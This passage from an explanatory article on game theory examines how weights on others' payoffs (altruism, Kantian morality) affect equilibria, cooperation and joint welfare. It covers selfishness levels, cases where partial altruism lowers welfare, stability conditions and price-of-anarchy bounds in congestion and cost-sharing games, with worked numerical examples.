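The same kind of ratio works for groups. At an outcome that maximises joint welfare, a player may still be able to gain g by switching to another action, while the others lose ℓ in total. An altruist won't switch if α is at least g/ℓ. The largest such ratio, over all players and all the switches that would benefit them, is the smallest weight that makes the outcome an equilibrium.

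Apt and Schäfer add β times joint welfare to each player's own payoff, and define the *selfishness level* of a game as the smallest β at which some equilibrium without randomised actions maximises joint welfare. To compute it, they divide a player's gain from deviating by the resulting fall in joint welfare. In Game A, a player who defects from mutual cooperation gains 2 and lowers joint welfare by 6, so the selfishness level is 1/3, which converts to α = 1/4. In Game B, the gain is 4 and the fall is 2, so the level is 2, or α = 2/3.

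α_C measures temptation, not how much the players stand to lose, because it doesn't depend on P, the payoff from mutual defection. If P in Game A were 1 instead of 4, the pair would lose 14 instead of 8 by both defecting, but the selfishness level would still be 1/3. Apt and Schäfer prove that for any positive selfishness level and any factor, there is a game with that level in which the best equilibrium falls short of the optimum by that factor.

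Here are some of their results, with conversions to α. A negative value means that the level is 0.

| Game | Selfishness level β | α |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma with n players: each can pay c to give every other player b | c/(b(n − 1) − c) | c/(b(n − 1)) |
| Public good: a fund multiplies contributions by m and divides the result equally among n players | (1 − m/n)/(m − 1) | (n − m)/(m(n − 1)) |
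| Traveller's dilemma with bonus k | (k − 1)/2 | (k − 1)/(k + 1) |
| Cost sharing: each player uses one facility and splits its cost with the other users (upper bound) | (highest cost)/(2 × lowest cost) − 1 | 1 − 2 × (lowest cost)/(highest cost) |
| Tragedy of the commons, Cournot and Bertrand competition | infinite | 1 |

Adding players lowers the α needed for cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma in the first row, because each cooperative act benefits more players. If c = 1 and b = 2, the required α is 0.5 with two players and 0.05 with eleven. In the public goods game, adding players raises the required α, because a contributor gets back a smaller share of its own contribution. If the fund doubles contributions, a group of four needs α = 1/3, and the requirement approaches 1/2 as the group grows.

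The cost-sharing bound doesn't depend on the number of players. Suppose Ann has to use a facility that costs 10, while Bob can share it and pay 5 or use another one alone for 3. If Bob uses the other one, he saves 2 but Ann pays 5 more, so he shares if α is at least 0.4, which is the value in the table.

An infinite selfishness level means that players must give others' payoffs as much weight as their own before the social optimum becomes an equilibrium. Apt and Schäfer describe it as meaning that no share of the social welfare is enough, but α stays below 1 in their formula. At α = 1, any outcome that maximises joint welfare must be an equilibrium.

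Their version of the tragedy of the commons illustrates why. Each player takes a fraction of a shared resource and receives that fraction multiplied by the fraction nobody took. With two players, joint welfare is highest when they take half the resource between them, for example a quarter each. If one player then takes an extra ε, that player gains ε/4 − ε² and the other loses ε/4. For a very small ε, the gain is almost as large as the loss, so for any α below 1, some small increase is worth making.

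A smaller weight still helps a great deal. In this two-player game, selfish players each take a third of the resource and achieve 89% of the maximum joint welfare. With α = 0.5, they each take two sevenths and achieve 98%. Apt and Schäfer suggest generalising their measure to a function that gives the best equilibrium's shortfall at every weight, which seems much more informative for games like this one.

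Cournot competition, in which firms choose quantities, has an infinite level for the same reason. In Bertrand competition, firms choose prices and the cheapest firm gets all the customers, so one that slightly undercuts its rival gains nearly everything the rival loses. A game with finitely many actions has an infinite level only if, at every optimum, some player could gain by moving alone to another optimum. The others would then lose exactly what that player gained.

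### One good equilibrium or a dominant action

The selfishness level requires only that some equilibrium be optimal, and other equilibria may be far worse. In the traveller's dilemma, two travellers each claim between 2 and 100. If the claims match, both receive that amount. Otherwise the lower claimant receives the lower claim plus k, and the higher claimant receives the lower claim minus k. With k = 2, both claiming 100 is an equilibrium at a weight of 1/3. But both claiming 2 is an equilibrium at every α below 1, because a traveller who alone claims more loses 2 and raises the other's payoff by 2.

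Apt and Schäfer considered requiring every equilibrium to be optimal, but rejected this because the weight needed would often be infinite. In their example, both players get 1 if both choose A, and nothing otherwise. Both choosing B is an equilibrium no matter how much the players care about each other, because neither can help anyone by switching alone.

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) use a stricter test, under which a dilemma is resolved only if the action that maximises joint welfare is *dominant*, meaning best whatever the others do. They argue that an optimal equilibrium isn't enough, because there may be several and the players may not know which to aim for. Even if there is only one, a player who suspects that the others will deviate from it may have reason to do so too. They restrict their definition of a social dilemma to games in which each player's cooperation always raises joint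 welfare, so equal concern is always enough to make cooperation dominant.

Their *symmetrical self-interest level* is the largest retained share s at which cooperation is dominant. With two players, α must be at least the larger of α_C and α_D, and s is then 1/(1 + α). Game A and Game B both have a self-interest level of 0.6, even though their selfishness levels differ by a factor of six. Which measure is more useful depends on what a designer controls. A designer who can start all the agents off cooperating may need only α_C, which is 1/4 in Game A. An agent that should cooperate regardless of what it expects its partners to do needs an α of 2/3 in either game.

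Willis and colleagues also extend the prisoner's dilemma to n players in several ways, including one in which a cooperator gives up c and provides a total benefit of b, divided equally among the others. Its self-interest level is b/(b + c(n − 1)). If b = 3 and c = 1, agents can keep three quarters of their rewards in a group of two, a third in a group of seven and about 3% in a group of 101. The corresponding α is c/b, or 1/3, in all three groups, even though the falling self-interest level makes the dilemma look drastically harder in larger groups.

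Contracts can let agents keep more of their rewards if agents choose whom to share with. Suppose three players sit in a circle and each one's cooperation gives 3 to the next player alone, at a cost of 1. If the agents must share equally, they can keep only 60% of their rewards. If each shares only with the player whose cooperation benefits it, they can keep 75%, however many players are in the circle. Willis and colleagues define the *general self-interest level* as the largest share such that every agent can keep at least that much. They find it by linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints. The program needs a constraint for each player and each combination of the others' actions, so it grows quickly with the number of players. On a laptop, a 17-player game took 86 seconds, and each extra player roughly tripled the time.

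Dominance can also be impossible with equal weights. In Willis and colleagues' three-player game Too Many Cooks in Prison, joint welfare is highest when exactly two players cooperate. A weight of 1/3 makes all three such outcomes equilibria, but because the players are interchangeable, equal weights can't make defecting dominant for one player and cooperating dominant for the other two. To make these choices dominant, the players have to agree in advance on who will defect and then share their rewards unequally, with each keeping only 3/11. For games played over many steps, the researchers estimate self-interest levels by training agents.

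### Agents who ask what would happen if others did the same

An altruist considers what its action does to others. One could instead build an agent that considers what it would earn if others acted as it does. Alger and Weibull (2013) call this agent *homo moralis* and compare its reasoning to Kant's instruction to act only on a principle that one could will to be a universal law. If the agent chooses x and the other player chooses y, its effective payoff is

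(1 − κ)π(x, y) + κπ(x, x)

Here π(x, y) is the agent's own material payoff, and κ, the *degree of morality*, runs from 0 for a selfish agent to 1 for a fully Kantian one. The formula doesn't include the other player's payoff, so a Kantian agent isn't a cooperative agent under the definition that uses altruism weights, even though it may cooperate reliably. The Kantian question also requires a symmetric game, or at least one in which the players might have been in each other's positions, because "acting the same way" otherwise has no clear meaning.

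In a prisoner's dilemma, a Kantian facing a cooperator gets R from cooperating and (1 − κ)T + κP from defecting. *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists* (Alger and Weibull, 2017) shows that it cooperates if κ is at least (T − R)/(T − P). Facing a defector, it gets (1 − κ)S + κR from cooperating and P from defecting, so it cooperates if κ is at least (P − S)/(R − S).

| Weight needed to cooperate | Altruist (α), Game A | Kantian (κ), Game A | Altruist (α), Game B | Kantian (κ), Game B |
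|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a cooperator | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| With a defector | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/3 |

Mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium at a lower weight for altruists than for Kantians when R − S exceeds T − P, as it does in Game A. The harm to its partner, R − S, deters an altruist from defecting, while a Kantian is deterred by the amount it would lose if its partner defected too, T − P. The condition R − S > T − P is equivalent to R + P > T + S, so it also separates the dilemmas that altruism turns into stag hunts from those it turns into games of chicken. In the donation game, all the thresholds are c/b.

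The Kantian thresholds for Game B assume that the agent must either cooperate or defect. If it can randomise, it needs κ = 2/3 to cooperate fully with a cooperator, which is the same threshold as for an altruist. Take a Kantian with κ = 0.6 who considers defecting 1% of the time against a partner who always cooperates. It would gain 0.04. If both players defected 1% of the time, they would hardly ever do so in the same round, and each would lose only about 0.02. The Kantian weights the gain by 0.4 and the loss by 0.6, which gives 0.016 against 0.012, so a little defection is worthwhile. Alger and Weibull give a formula for the equilibrium between two such agents, in which each cooperates 87.5% of the time. Two altruists with α = 0.6 cooperate equally often in the randomised equilibrium of Game B.

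The two kinds of agent are therefore harder to tell apart than you would expect from their formulas. The 2013 paper's main claim is that evolution favours Kantian agents whose κ equals the degree to which agents tend to meet their own type, which is 1/2 for siblings. *Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists* gives a counterexample to this result and a way to repair it. It also finds that when randomised equilibria are allowed, any stable preference leads to the same behaviour as ordinary altruism.

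Kantians and altruists behave differently in coordination games. Alger and Weibull consider a group of n people who each follow one of two norms. For each other person who follows the same norm, a person gets a if it is the better norm and b if it is the worse one, where a > b. Suppose everybody follows the worse norm. An altruist who switched alone would get nothing and reduce each other person's payoff by b, so no altruism weight makes switching worthwhile. A Kantian evaluates switching as if each of the others would copy it with probability κ, so it compares the (n − 1)b it gets now with κ(n − 1)a. It switches if κ is above b/a. If a is twice b, a group of people with κ above 0.5 can't remain stuck on the worse norm.

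A lone Kantian in a large enough group of selfish people makes everyone worse off, though, because it switches to the better norm and nobody follows. Whether others follow depends on how morality varies across the group. If the better norm's payoff is four times the worse one's, someone with κ above 0.25 switches even if nobody else has. Someone with κ = 0.1 switches once about 14% of the others have, and a selfish person switches once 20% have. At that ratio, a fifth of the population committed to the better norm is enough to bring over the rest, even if all the others are selfish.

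## Checking whether more altruism lowers joint welfare

In some games, players who care about each other can all end up with lower material payoffs than selfish players would. A designer who knows what weight makes cooperation an equilibrium therefore can't assume that any smaller weight is at least as good as none.

*When Altruism Lowers Total Welfare* (Corts, 2006) identifies two ways altruism can lower joint welfare. Altruism can create a coordination problem that selfish players don't have. Even without a coordination problem, players who care about each other, but less than they care about themselves, can end up with lower joint welfare. A game with two actions per player is enough to illustrate either case.

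### Helping each other into a worse outcome

Suppose Ann and Bob can each spend the day on their own work or on the other's. Each is better at their own.

| | Bob does his own work | Bob helps Ann |
|---|---|---|
| Ann does her own work | 5, 5 | 6, 0 |
| Ann helps Bob | 0, 6 | 4, 4 |

If Ann and Bob are selfish, each does their own work whatever the other does, and joint welfare is 10, the highest in the table. If both instead have α = 0.6 and Bob is helping Ann, she gets an effective payoff of 4 + 0.6 × 4 = 6.4 from helping him and 6 from doing her own work, so she helps. The same goes for Bob, so helping each other is now an equilibrium, with joint welfare of 8.

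Both doing their own work is still an equilibrium, so the altruists could do as well as the selfish pair. But unlike the selfish pair, they have to coordinate. The bad equilibrium appears at α = 0.5, and no higher weight removes it. Even at α = 1, Ann compares 8 from helping with 6 from not helping someone who is spending the day on her work. A short conversation would probably solve the problem for two people in an office, but that might not be possible for a large group or for agents that can't communicate.

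The second problem doesn't involve coordination. Suppose Ann and Bob fish in the same lake. Ann has a good net, which she can keep or lend to Bob for the season. Bob can fish all day or only in the mornings, and fishing all day leaves much less for Ann.

| | Bob fishes in the mornings | Bob fishes all day |
|---|---|---|
| Ann keeps the net | 14, 2 | 6, 1 |
| Ann lends the net | 13, 5 | 2, 11 |

If Ann is selfish, she keeps the net. Without it, a full day's fishing isn't worth the effort to Bob, so he fishes only in the mornings and joint welfare is 16.

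With α = 0.5, Ann lends the net if Bob gains more than twice what she loses. She loses 1 and he gains 3 if he fishes in the mornings, and she loses 4 and he gains 10 if he fishes all day, so she lends it either way. Once Bob has the net, he gains 6 and Ann loses 11 if he fishes all day. Her loss is less than twice his gain, so he fishes all day. This is the only equilibrium, and joint welfare is 13.

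Joint welfare falls because Ann's generosity gives Bob a tempting opportunity, and he doesn't care about her enough to resist it. At any weight above 6/11 (about 0.55), he would fish only in the mornings and joint welfare would be 18. The harm occurs when α is between about 0.36 and 0.55, so a designer who tried only α = 0 and α = 1 would miss it. Between 1/3 and 0.4, the only equilibrium has both players randomising, and its expected joint welfare drops below 16 once α passes about 0.36. Ann and Bob choose at the same time here, but losses can also arise when people act first and count on being helped.

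More altruism would fix this game, but it doesn't reliably help in general. *Trade among moral agents with information asymmetries* (2025) studies three trade games and finds that altruism produces efficient results only when it is high enough, and that in some cases even a very high weight doesn't achieve full efficiency.

### What stability has to do with it

In both games, the players jump from one pair of actions to another. Milchtaich studies what happens when an equilibrium moves gradually as α rises, which requires strategies that can change gradually, such as probabilities, prices or quantities. His main result concerns symmetric games in which all players have the same weight.

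Suppose two players both use strategy y, and consider some nearby strategy x. Write u(x, y) for the effective payoff from playing x against y. The first player to switch from y to x gains u(x, y) − u(y, y). The second player, who switches after the first has done so, gains u(x, x) − u(y, x). Strategy y is *stable* if these gains add up to less than zero for every nearby x:

[u(x, y) − u(y, y)] + [u(x, x) − u(y, x)] < 0

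It is *definitely unstable* if they add up to more than zero for every nearby x. At an equilibrium the first player can't gain by switching, so instability requires that the second player gain by switching to the new strategy after the first has.

Let y_α be the equilibrium strategy at weight α, and suppose it changes continuously with α. Each player's material payoff is π(y_α, y_α). Milchtaich proves that, under some technical conditions, this payoff rises with α if y_α is stable throughout and falls with α if y_α is definitely unstable throughout. The result extends to any number of players if the definition of stability averages the gains of the first player to switch, the second, and so on to the last.

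For two players, the reason takes only a few lines. Let y be the equilibrium at α and x the equilibrium at a slightly higher weight α′. Let G = π(x, x) − π(y, y) be the material gain to each player if both move to the new strategy. Let L = π(x, y) − π(y, x) be how far ahead of the other a player would be if it alone used the new strategy. Substituting the altruist's effective payoff into the left side of the inequality gives

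(1 + α)G + (1 − α)L

Since y is stable at α, this sum is negative. Since x is stable at α′, the sum for switching back from x to y is negative there, so the same expression with α′ in place of α is positive. If G were zero or negative, L would have to be positive to make the sum positive at α′. But then raising the weight from α to α′ could not raise either term, so the sum couldn't have gone from negative to positive. So G is positive, and both players are materially better off at the higher weight. If both strategies are definitely unstable, all the signs reverse and G is negative.

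Milchtaich illustrates this with a version of rock-scissors-paper in which the stakes are unequal. The numbers are the row player's payoffs.

| | Column plays first | Column plays second | Column plays third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row plays first | 0 | −3 | 2 |
| Row plays second | 6 | 0 | −2 |
| Row plays third | −1 | 3 | 0 |

In the only equilibrium, both players randomise over all three actions. Selfish players choose the first, second and third actions with probabilities of about 25%, 22% and 53%. With α = 0.4, the probabilities are 21%, 30% and 49%. This equilibrium is stable, and each player's material payoff rises from 0.411 to 0.437.

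If every number in the table changes sign, the equilibrium probabilities stay the same, because a player who was indifferent among the three actions still is. But the equilibrium is then definitely unstable, and altruism makes both players worse off.

| α | Material payoff, original game | Material payoff, signs reversed |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.406 | −0.406 |
| 0 | 0.411 | −0.411 |
| 0.4 | 0.437 | −0.437 |

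In the reversed game, spiteful players do best and altruists do worst, even though both players put the same weight on each other's payoffs and there is only one equilibrium.

### The mixed equilibria of Games A and B

With two actions, the test is much simpler. A symmetric equilibrium in which both players randomise is stable if R + P < T + S and definitely unstable if R + P > T + S. The same comparison determines whether altruism turns a prisoner's dilemma into chicken or a stag hunt, and it doesn't depend on α.

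In Game A, R + P is the larger sum, so the mixed equilibrium is unstable. Each player cooperates with probability (2 − 3α)/(1 + α), which is 1/3 at α = 0.5. Each then has a material payoff of

8 × 1/9 + 10 × 2/9 + 4 × 4/9 = 4.89

The three terms come from mutual cooperation, the two ways in which one player cooperates alone, and mutual defection. At α = 0.6, the probability of cooperating is only 1/8 and the payoff falls to 4.28. When a player cares more about the other's payoff, cooperation becomes more attractive to them, so the other player has to cooperate less often to keep them indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

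In Game B, R + P is the smaller sum, so the mixed equilibrium is stable. Raising α from 0.4 to 0.5 raises the probability of cooperating from 0.43 to 0.67 and the material payoff from 4.20 to 5.11. The stability result assumes that the players come from a single pool and can't tell which of them is "row" and which is "column". With fixed roles, the mixed equilibrium is unstable. If the row player cooperates a little too often, the column player has a reason to defect, which gives the row player a reason to cooperate even more, until the row player always cooperates and the column player never does.

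Milchtaich also gives an equivalent test for symmetric two-player games with finitely many actions. For a positive α, strategy y is stable if, for every nearby x,

π(y, y) > (1 − α)π(x, y) + απ(x, x)

The right-hand side is the effective payoff of Alger and Weibull's Kantian agent, with α as its degree of morality. So a strategy is stable among altruists exactly when a Kantian with the same weight, facing others who use that strategy, would do worse by switching to any nearby strategy. This explains why altruists and Kantians with a weight of 0.6 cooperate equally often in Game B.

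### When only some of the population is altruistic

Milchtaich's theorem assumes that everyone has the same weight. Hill, Brown and Paarporn (2024), in *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games*, study a large population that contains both altruists and selfish agents. If a fraction u of the population cooperates, the average material payoff is

W(u) = P + (S + T − 2P)u + (R + P − S − T)u²

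Selfish agents maximise their own payoffs. Altruists cooperate if slightly more cooperation would raise W and defect if it would lower W, which amounts to α = 1. *Altruistic perversity* occurs if the worst equilibrium with altruists has lower average welfare than the best equilibrium of an entirely selfish population.

Hill and colleagues prove that more altruism can lower joint welfare only if W is convex, meaning that its graph curves upwards. If W is concave, altruists always push the population towards the peak of W. In their concave example, a prisoner's dilemma with T = 6, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1, a large enough group of altruists raises the average payoff from 2 to 3.125. Three quarters of the population cooperate at that point, and the average is slightly higher than the 3 they would get if everyone cooperated.

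A convex W has a valley instead of a peak. In their main example, R = 21, S = 1, T = 22 and P = 20, so that

W(u) = 20 − 17u + 18u²

In a selfish population, everyone defects and gets 20. A single cooperator would lower the average payoff W, because it would lose 19 and add only 2 to the payoffs of others. As the share of cooperators u grows, W falls to just under 16 at u = 17/36, or about 47%, then rises to 21 when everyone cooperates. At the minimum, a little more cooperation doesn't change W, so altruists are indifferent and the population is in equilibrium, with an average payoff 20% lower than in the selfish population. This equilibrium requires at least 47% of the population to be altruists, since selfish agents won't cooperate.

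Convexity alone doesn't cause harm. In Game A, W(u) = 4 + 2u + 2u² is convex, but every additional cooperator raises the average payoff. Among prisoner's dilemmas, the harm arises when 2P is also larger than S + T, because the first cooperators then lose more than others gain. In congestion games, where drivers share roads, the size of the altruistic group matters differently. *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Brown, 2020) finds that the worst-case harm is greatest when exactly half the traffic is altruistic.

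### How much the unstable cases matter

The mixed equilibrium in Game A is unstable, so a population is unlikely to stay there. The probability of cooperating in this equilibrium is also the level of trust a player needs in order to cooperate, so the equilibrium is better understood as a tipping point between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Raising α from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the tipping point from 1/3 to 1/8, which makes mutual cooperation easier to reach. Joint welfare at the equilibrium falls from 4.89 to 4.28 because the tipping point is lower, so the fall is a sign that altruism is helping.

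Larger groups can behave in the same way. In a public-good game that Milchtaich analyses, each member of a very large population decides how much of an endowment of 1 to contribute. Suppose that when the average contribution is y, everyone receives 1.2y + 0.5y². An extra unit is then worth 1.2 + y to the group, so each contribution makes further ones more productive. An altruist is indifferent about contributing when α(1.2 + y) = 1, which happens at an average contribution of 80% if α = 1/2 and 30% if α = 2/3. The equilibrium contribution is therefore much lower in the more altruistic population. But everyone wants to contribute everything when the average is above the equilibrium level, and nothing when it is below, so the more altruistic population can reach full contribution from a much lower starting average.

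Not every loss can be dismissed on these grounds. The equilibrium at the bottom of the valley in Hill and colleagues' example is unstable in the same way, since one more cooperator would give all the altruists a reason to cooperate. But suppose that altruists make up half the population and all of them cooperate. The cooperators get 11 each and the defectors get 21, for an average of 16, which is still 20% below what selfish agents achieve. If an altruist switched to defecting, they would gain 10 and the others would lose 11, so the altruists strictly prefer to keep cooperating, and the defectors strictly prefer to keep defecting.

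Hill and colleagues include this equilibrium in their formulas, but they concentrate on the one in the valley and leave stability under evolutionary dynamics to future work. This equilibrium remains worse than universal defection until altruists make up 17/18 (about 94%) of the population. Universal defection is also an equilibrium, so whether the harm occurs depends on how the population starts. Having all the agents start by cooperating works well in a group of altruists playing Game A, but it would cause the harm here.

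Ann and Bob's bad outcomes are also stable. When they help each other at work, each would be strictly worse off, by their own effective payoff, if they stopped alone. The same is true when Ann lends the net and Bob fishes all day. This doesn't contradict Milchtaich's theorem, which covers gradual changes in a single equilibrium and doesn't rule out jumps to a worse one. His extension to games with different roles doesn't rule out the fishing outcome either, because in a finite game with fixed roles, an equilibrium is stable in the required sense only if the players choose definite actions, which can't change gradually.

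The definition of "stable" matters too. In the *replicator dynamics*, a standard model of evolution and imitation, an action becomes more common if it earns more than the population average. Milchtaich gives another version of rock-scissors-paper in which a population that starts with any mixture of all three actions converges to the equilibrium under these dynamics. Yet raising α from 0 to 0.4 lowers the material payoff there from 0.069 to 0.038. The equilibrium is stable under the replicator dynamics but not by the definition in his theorem, which considers only the players' incentives and makes no assumption about how they adjust. A designer therefore can't conclude that more altruism would help just because the agents' behaviour settles during training.

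More altruism is less likely to lower joint welfare among animals. *Comparative statics of games between relatives* (Milchtaich, 2006) raises the possibility that two relatives could both lose by behaving as Hamilton's theory of kin selection predicts. But a strategy that no mutant can invade must be stable in the sense of the theorem, so Milchtaich expects a population of somewhat closer relatives to do at least as well in the same game. He suggests that competition between groups may then favour altruism.

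Some games are safe at every weight. Milchtaich proves that altruism never lowers the payoff at a symmetric equilibrium of a symmetric two-player game if, for every pair of different strategies x and y,

π(x, x) − π(y, x) < π(x, y) − π(y, y)

The condition is that switching from y to x is less profitable when the other player is using x than when they are using y. It depends only on material payoffs, so a designer has to check it once rather than for each α. It also ensures that there is only one symmetric equilibrium at each weight, which rules out harmful jumps between symmetric equilibria. Game B satisfies the condition, as do all symmetric two-action games with R + P < T + S.

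For two identical firms that choose quantities, more altruism does not lower joint profits if total revenue is a strictly concave function of total output. Without strict concavity, it can, as in Milchtaich's example, where the firms have one stable equilibrium and an unstable one with higher output and lower profits. At the unstable equilibrium, a little mutual spite would raise both firms' profits.

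### A procedure for checking a weight

When no such shortcut applies, a designer can check a proposed weight directly.

1. Find the equilibria of the game with selfish players and record joint welfare at each.
2. Build the transformed game at the proposed α and list all its equilibria, including those in which players randomise.
3. Test each one for stability. An equilibrium is stable if every player would be strictly worse off, by its own effective payoff, after switching alone. For a mixed equilibrium, use the inequality for switching gains, and if the agents will learn by some known process, simulate that process as well.
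4. Return to the material payoffs, compute joint welfare at each equilibrium of the transformed game, and compare it with the selfish result.

This is what the procedure finds for four of the games above. Joint welfare is the total for both players.

| Game and weight | Equilibrium | Stable? | Joint welfare | Joint welfare if selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game A, α = 0.5 | Both cooperate | Yes | 16 | 8 |
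| | Both defect | Yes | 8 | 8 |
| | Each cooperates with probability 1/3 | No | 9.8 | 8 |
| Game B, α = 0.5 | One cooperates, one defects | With fixed roles | 10 | 4 |
| | Each cooperates with probability 2/3 | Without fixed roles | 10.2 | 4 |
| Work, α = 0.6 | Each does their own work | Yes | 10 | 10 |
| | Each helps the other | Yes | 8 | 10 |
| | Each helps with probability 11/12 | No | 7.7 | 10 |
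| Fishing, α = 0.5 | Ann lends the net, Bob fishes all day | Yes | 13 | 16 |

The weight passes in Games A and B, where no equilibrium is worse than the selfish one, and fails in the fishing game, where the only equilibrium is worse. Whether it passes in the work game is a matter of judgement. If the agents start out doing their own work, they have no reason to stop, so the bad equilibrium may never arise. But a designer who can't control how they start should count this game as a failure. Hill and colleagues' index is similarly cautious, since it compares the worst equilibrium with altruists to the best one without them.

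The check is worth repeating at other weights, because safety at one weight doesn't imply safety at another. In the fishing game, altruism is harmless at α = 0.3, harmful at 0.5 and better than selfishness at 0.6. Milchtaich also gives a symmetric game with four actions in which the payoff at the fully mixed equilibrium falls as α rises from 0 to 0.584, and then rises. If some agents may be selfish, the check should also include mixed populations. In Hill and colleagues' example, agents get 21 each when all of them are altruists who cooperate. Replacing a tenth of them with selfish agents lowers the average to 19.3, which is less than the 20 each would get in an entirely selfish population.

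## Bounding the worst outcome in games with many players

Listing every equilibrium is practical for two players with two actions each, but not for the thousands of drivers in a city. Computer scientists instead prove limits on how bad an equilibrium can be in any game of a given type. Much of this work concerns *congestion games*, in which each player chooses a set of resources, such as the roads on a route. Each resource becomes worse for its users as more players choose it.

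The *price of anarchy* is the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. For a class of games, it is the largest ratio any game in the class can produce. Players in congestion games minimise costs, so an altruist minimises its own cost plus α times the sum of the others' costs. These effective costs determine the equilibria, but the price of anarchy compares material costs. Bilò (2013) notes in *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context* that a congestion game with unrestricted costs can represent a prisoner's dilemma, whose equilibrium can be arbitrarily bad. Most results therefore assume that costs rise in some regular way, the simplest being *linear*, where each extra user adds the same amount.

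### When each driver is a tiny part of the traffic

Suppose many drivers can each take either a highway, which always takes 60 minutes, or a short road, which takes 60x minutes if a fraction x of the drivers use it. Selfish drivers all take the short road, since it is never slower, and everyone spends 60 minutes. If half of them took the highway, the average would be 45 minutes, so the price of anarchy is 4/3.

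An altruistic driver also counts the delay they impose on others, weighted by α. Each extra driver on the short road slows many trips slightly, by a total of 60x minutes, so an altruistic driver treats the road as taking 60x(1 + α) minutes. With α = 0.5, this equals 60 when two thirds of the drivers use the short road. The average trip then takes 46.7 minutes, 4% above the minimum.

This isn't the worst case for α = 0.5. If the highway took 90 minutes, all the altruists would use the short road and spend 60 minutes, although the best possible average would be 56.25. In general, the worst highway takes 60(1 + α) minutes, and the ratio is

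4/(3 + 2α − α²)

Chen and Kempe (2008) proved in *Altruism, selfishness, and spite in traffic routing* that no road network with linear delays can do worse than this. They also proved a limit of 1/α for any network and almost any pattern of rising delays.

The 1/α bound can be derived by adding the drivers to their roads one at a time. Each driver has a delay of d and adds a total of e to the delays of those already there, so the sum of d + e over all drivers is the total delay. Altruists settle where the sum of d + αe is as small as possible. This second sum is always between α times the total delay and the total delay itself. The total delay at the equilibrium is therefore at most 1/α times the second sum there. That sum is no larger than it would be at the best outcome, where it is at most the lowest possible total delay. The total delay at the equilibrium is thus at most 1/α times the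 lowest possible.

### Altruists who won't leave

The results change when each player is large enough to affect the others noticeably. Suppose Ann and Bob each need storage space. One warehouse costs 1 a month and another, which is no better, costs 3. People who use the same warehouse split the rent.

| Rent paid by Ann, Bob | Bob uses the cheap one | Bob uses the expensive one |
|---|---|---|
| Ann uses the cheap one | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 3 |
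| Ann uses the expensive one | 3, 1 | 1.5, 1.5 |

If both are selfish and start in the expensive warehouse, Ann moves to the cheap one, where she pays 1 instead of 1.5. Bob then has to pay 3 alone, so he follows her. The only equilibrium is for both to use the cheap warehouse, at a total cost of 1.

With α = 0.5, Ann's effective cost is 1.5 + 0.75 = 2.25 if she stays and 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 if she leaves, so she stays. Bob reasons the same way, and they keep paying a total of 3. Each would save 1 if they left together, but whoever leaves first saves only 0.5 and raises the other's cost by 1.5. A selfish player ignores this harm and leaves, which gives the other a reason to follow. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2014) explain in *Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy* that altruists accept more outcomes as stable because they care about the people a switch would affect.

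The trap gets worse in larger groups. Suppose n people share a facility that costs C, while another costs 1. Someone who switches alone saves C/n − 1 and raises the others' costs by C/n in total. An altruist stays if α × C/n is at least C/n − 1, which is true for any C up to n/(1 − α). Ten people with α = 0.5 can be stuck paying 20 times what they need to. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, proved that n/(1 − α) is the worst possible ratio for cost-sharing games.

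Ann and Bob's trap appears once α reaches 1/3. With these two prices, that is also the weight at which Apt and Schäfer's bound for cost sharing guarantees that some equilibrium is optimal. Players who are reluctant to leave a partner with the bill tend to stay in good arrangements as well as bad ones.

Drivers can get stuck in a similar way. Chen and colleagues construct a game in which each of three drivers chooses between a short route and a long one. The short routes don't overlap with each other, but each long route overlaps with both of the others. In the version for α = 0.5, each driver's cost is 2.5 if all take their short routes and 7 if all take their long ones. When all are on their long routes, a driver who switches alone saves 0.5 but adds 1 to the other two drivers' combined cost, because the short route uses roads they are already on. With α = 0.5 these effects cancel, so staying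 on the long routes is an equilibrium, at 2.8 times the minimum cost. Selfish drivers would switch, and their only equilibrium without randomising is the best outcome.

### How the limits depend on α

The table gives the price of anarchy for several classes of games when everyone has the same α.

| Class of games | Price of anarchy | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny drivers, general delays | 1/α | unbounded | 2 | 1 |
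| Tiny drivers, linear delays | 4/(3 + 2α − α²) | 1.33 | 1.07 | 1 |
| Discrete players, linear costs | (5 + 4α)/(2 + α) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3 |
| Cost sharing, n players | n/(1 − α) | n | 2n | unbounded |
| Valid utility games | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Discrete players who each pick one resource from the same list, linear costs | 4/(3 + α) | 1.33 | 1.14 | 1 |

In a *valid utility game*, players choose resources to create value, and the total value depends only on which resources at least one player has chosen, with diminishing returns. Each player's payoff must be at least what that player adds to the total. Suppose Ann can serve the north village or the south village, while Bob can serve the north village or stay at home. Joint welfare is the number of villages served. Ann earns 1 wherever she goes, and Bob earns 1 only if he has the north to himself. If Ann serves the north and Bob stays at home, joint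 welfare is 1, although it would be 2 if Ann served the south and Bob the north. If only one of them switches, joint welfare stays at 1 and nobody's payoff changes, so this is an equilibrium at every α.

The last row of the table is more encouraging. When all players choose one resource each from the same list and costs are linear, some player can always lower the total cost by moving, unless it is already at its minimum. Full altruists would make that move, so they can't get stuck above the minimum. This result depends on how costs rise. *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games* (Hoefer and Skopalik, 2009) gives an example with three full altruists and two resources. The first resource costs each user 16, 32 or 36, depending on whether it has one, two or three users, and the second always costs 45. If all three use the first, the total is 108. Nobody moves, because one player moving would raise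 the total to 109, although two moving would lower it to 106.

Some papers report worse outcomes because they allow weights above 1. Bilò reports that the price of anarchy for linear costs grows without limit as altruism rises from 0 to 1, but measures altruism by the weight w in the mixture formula, where 0.5 means equal concern and 1 means ignoring oneself. In terms of α, the price of anarchy is 2 + α once α exceeds 1. For the one-resource games, it is lowest at equal concern (α = 1) and then rises as (3 + α)/4, exceeding the selfish value only when α is above 7/3.

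### What a worst-case limit covers

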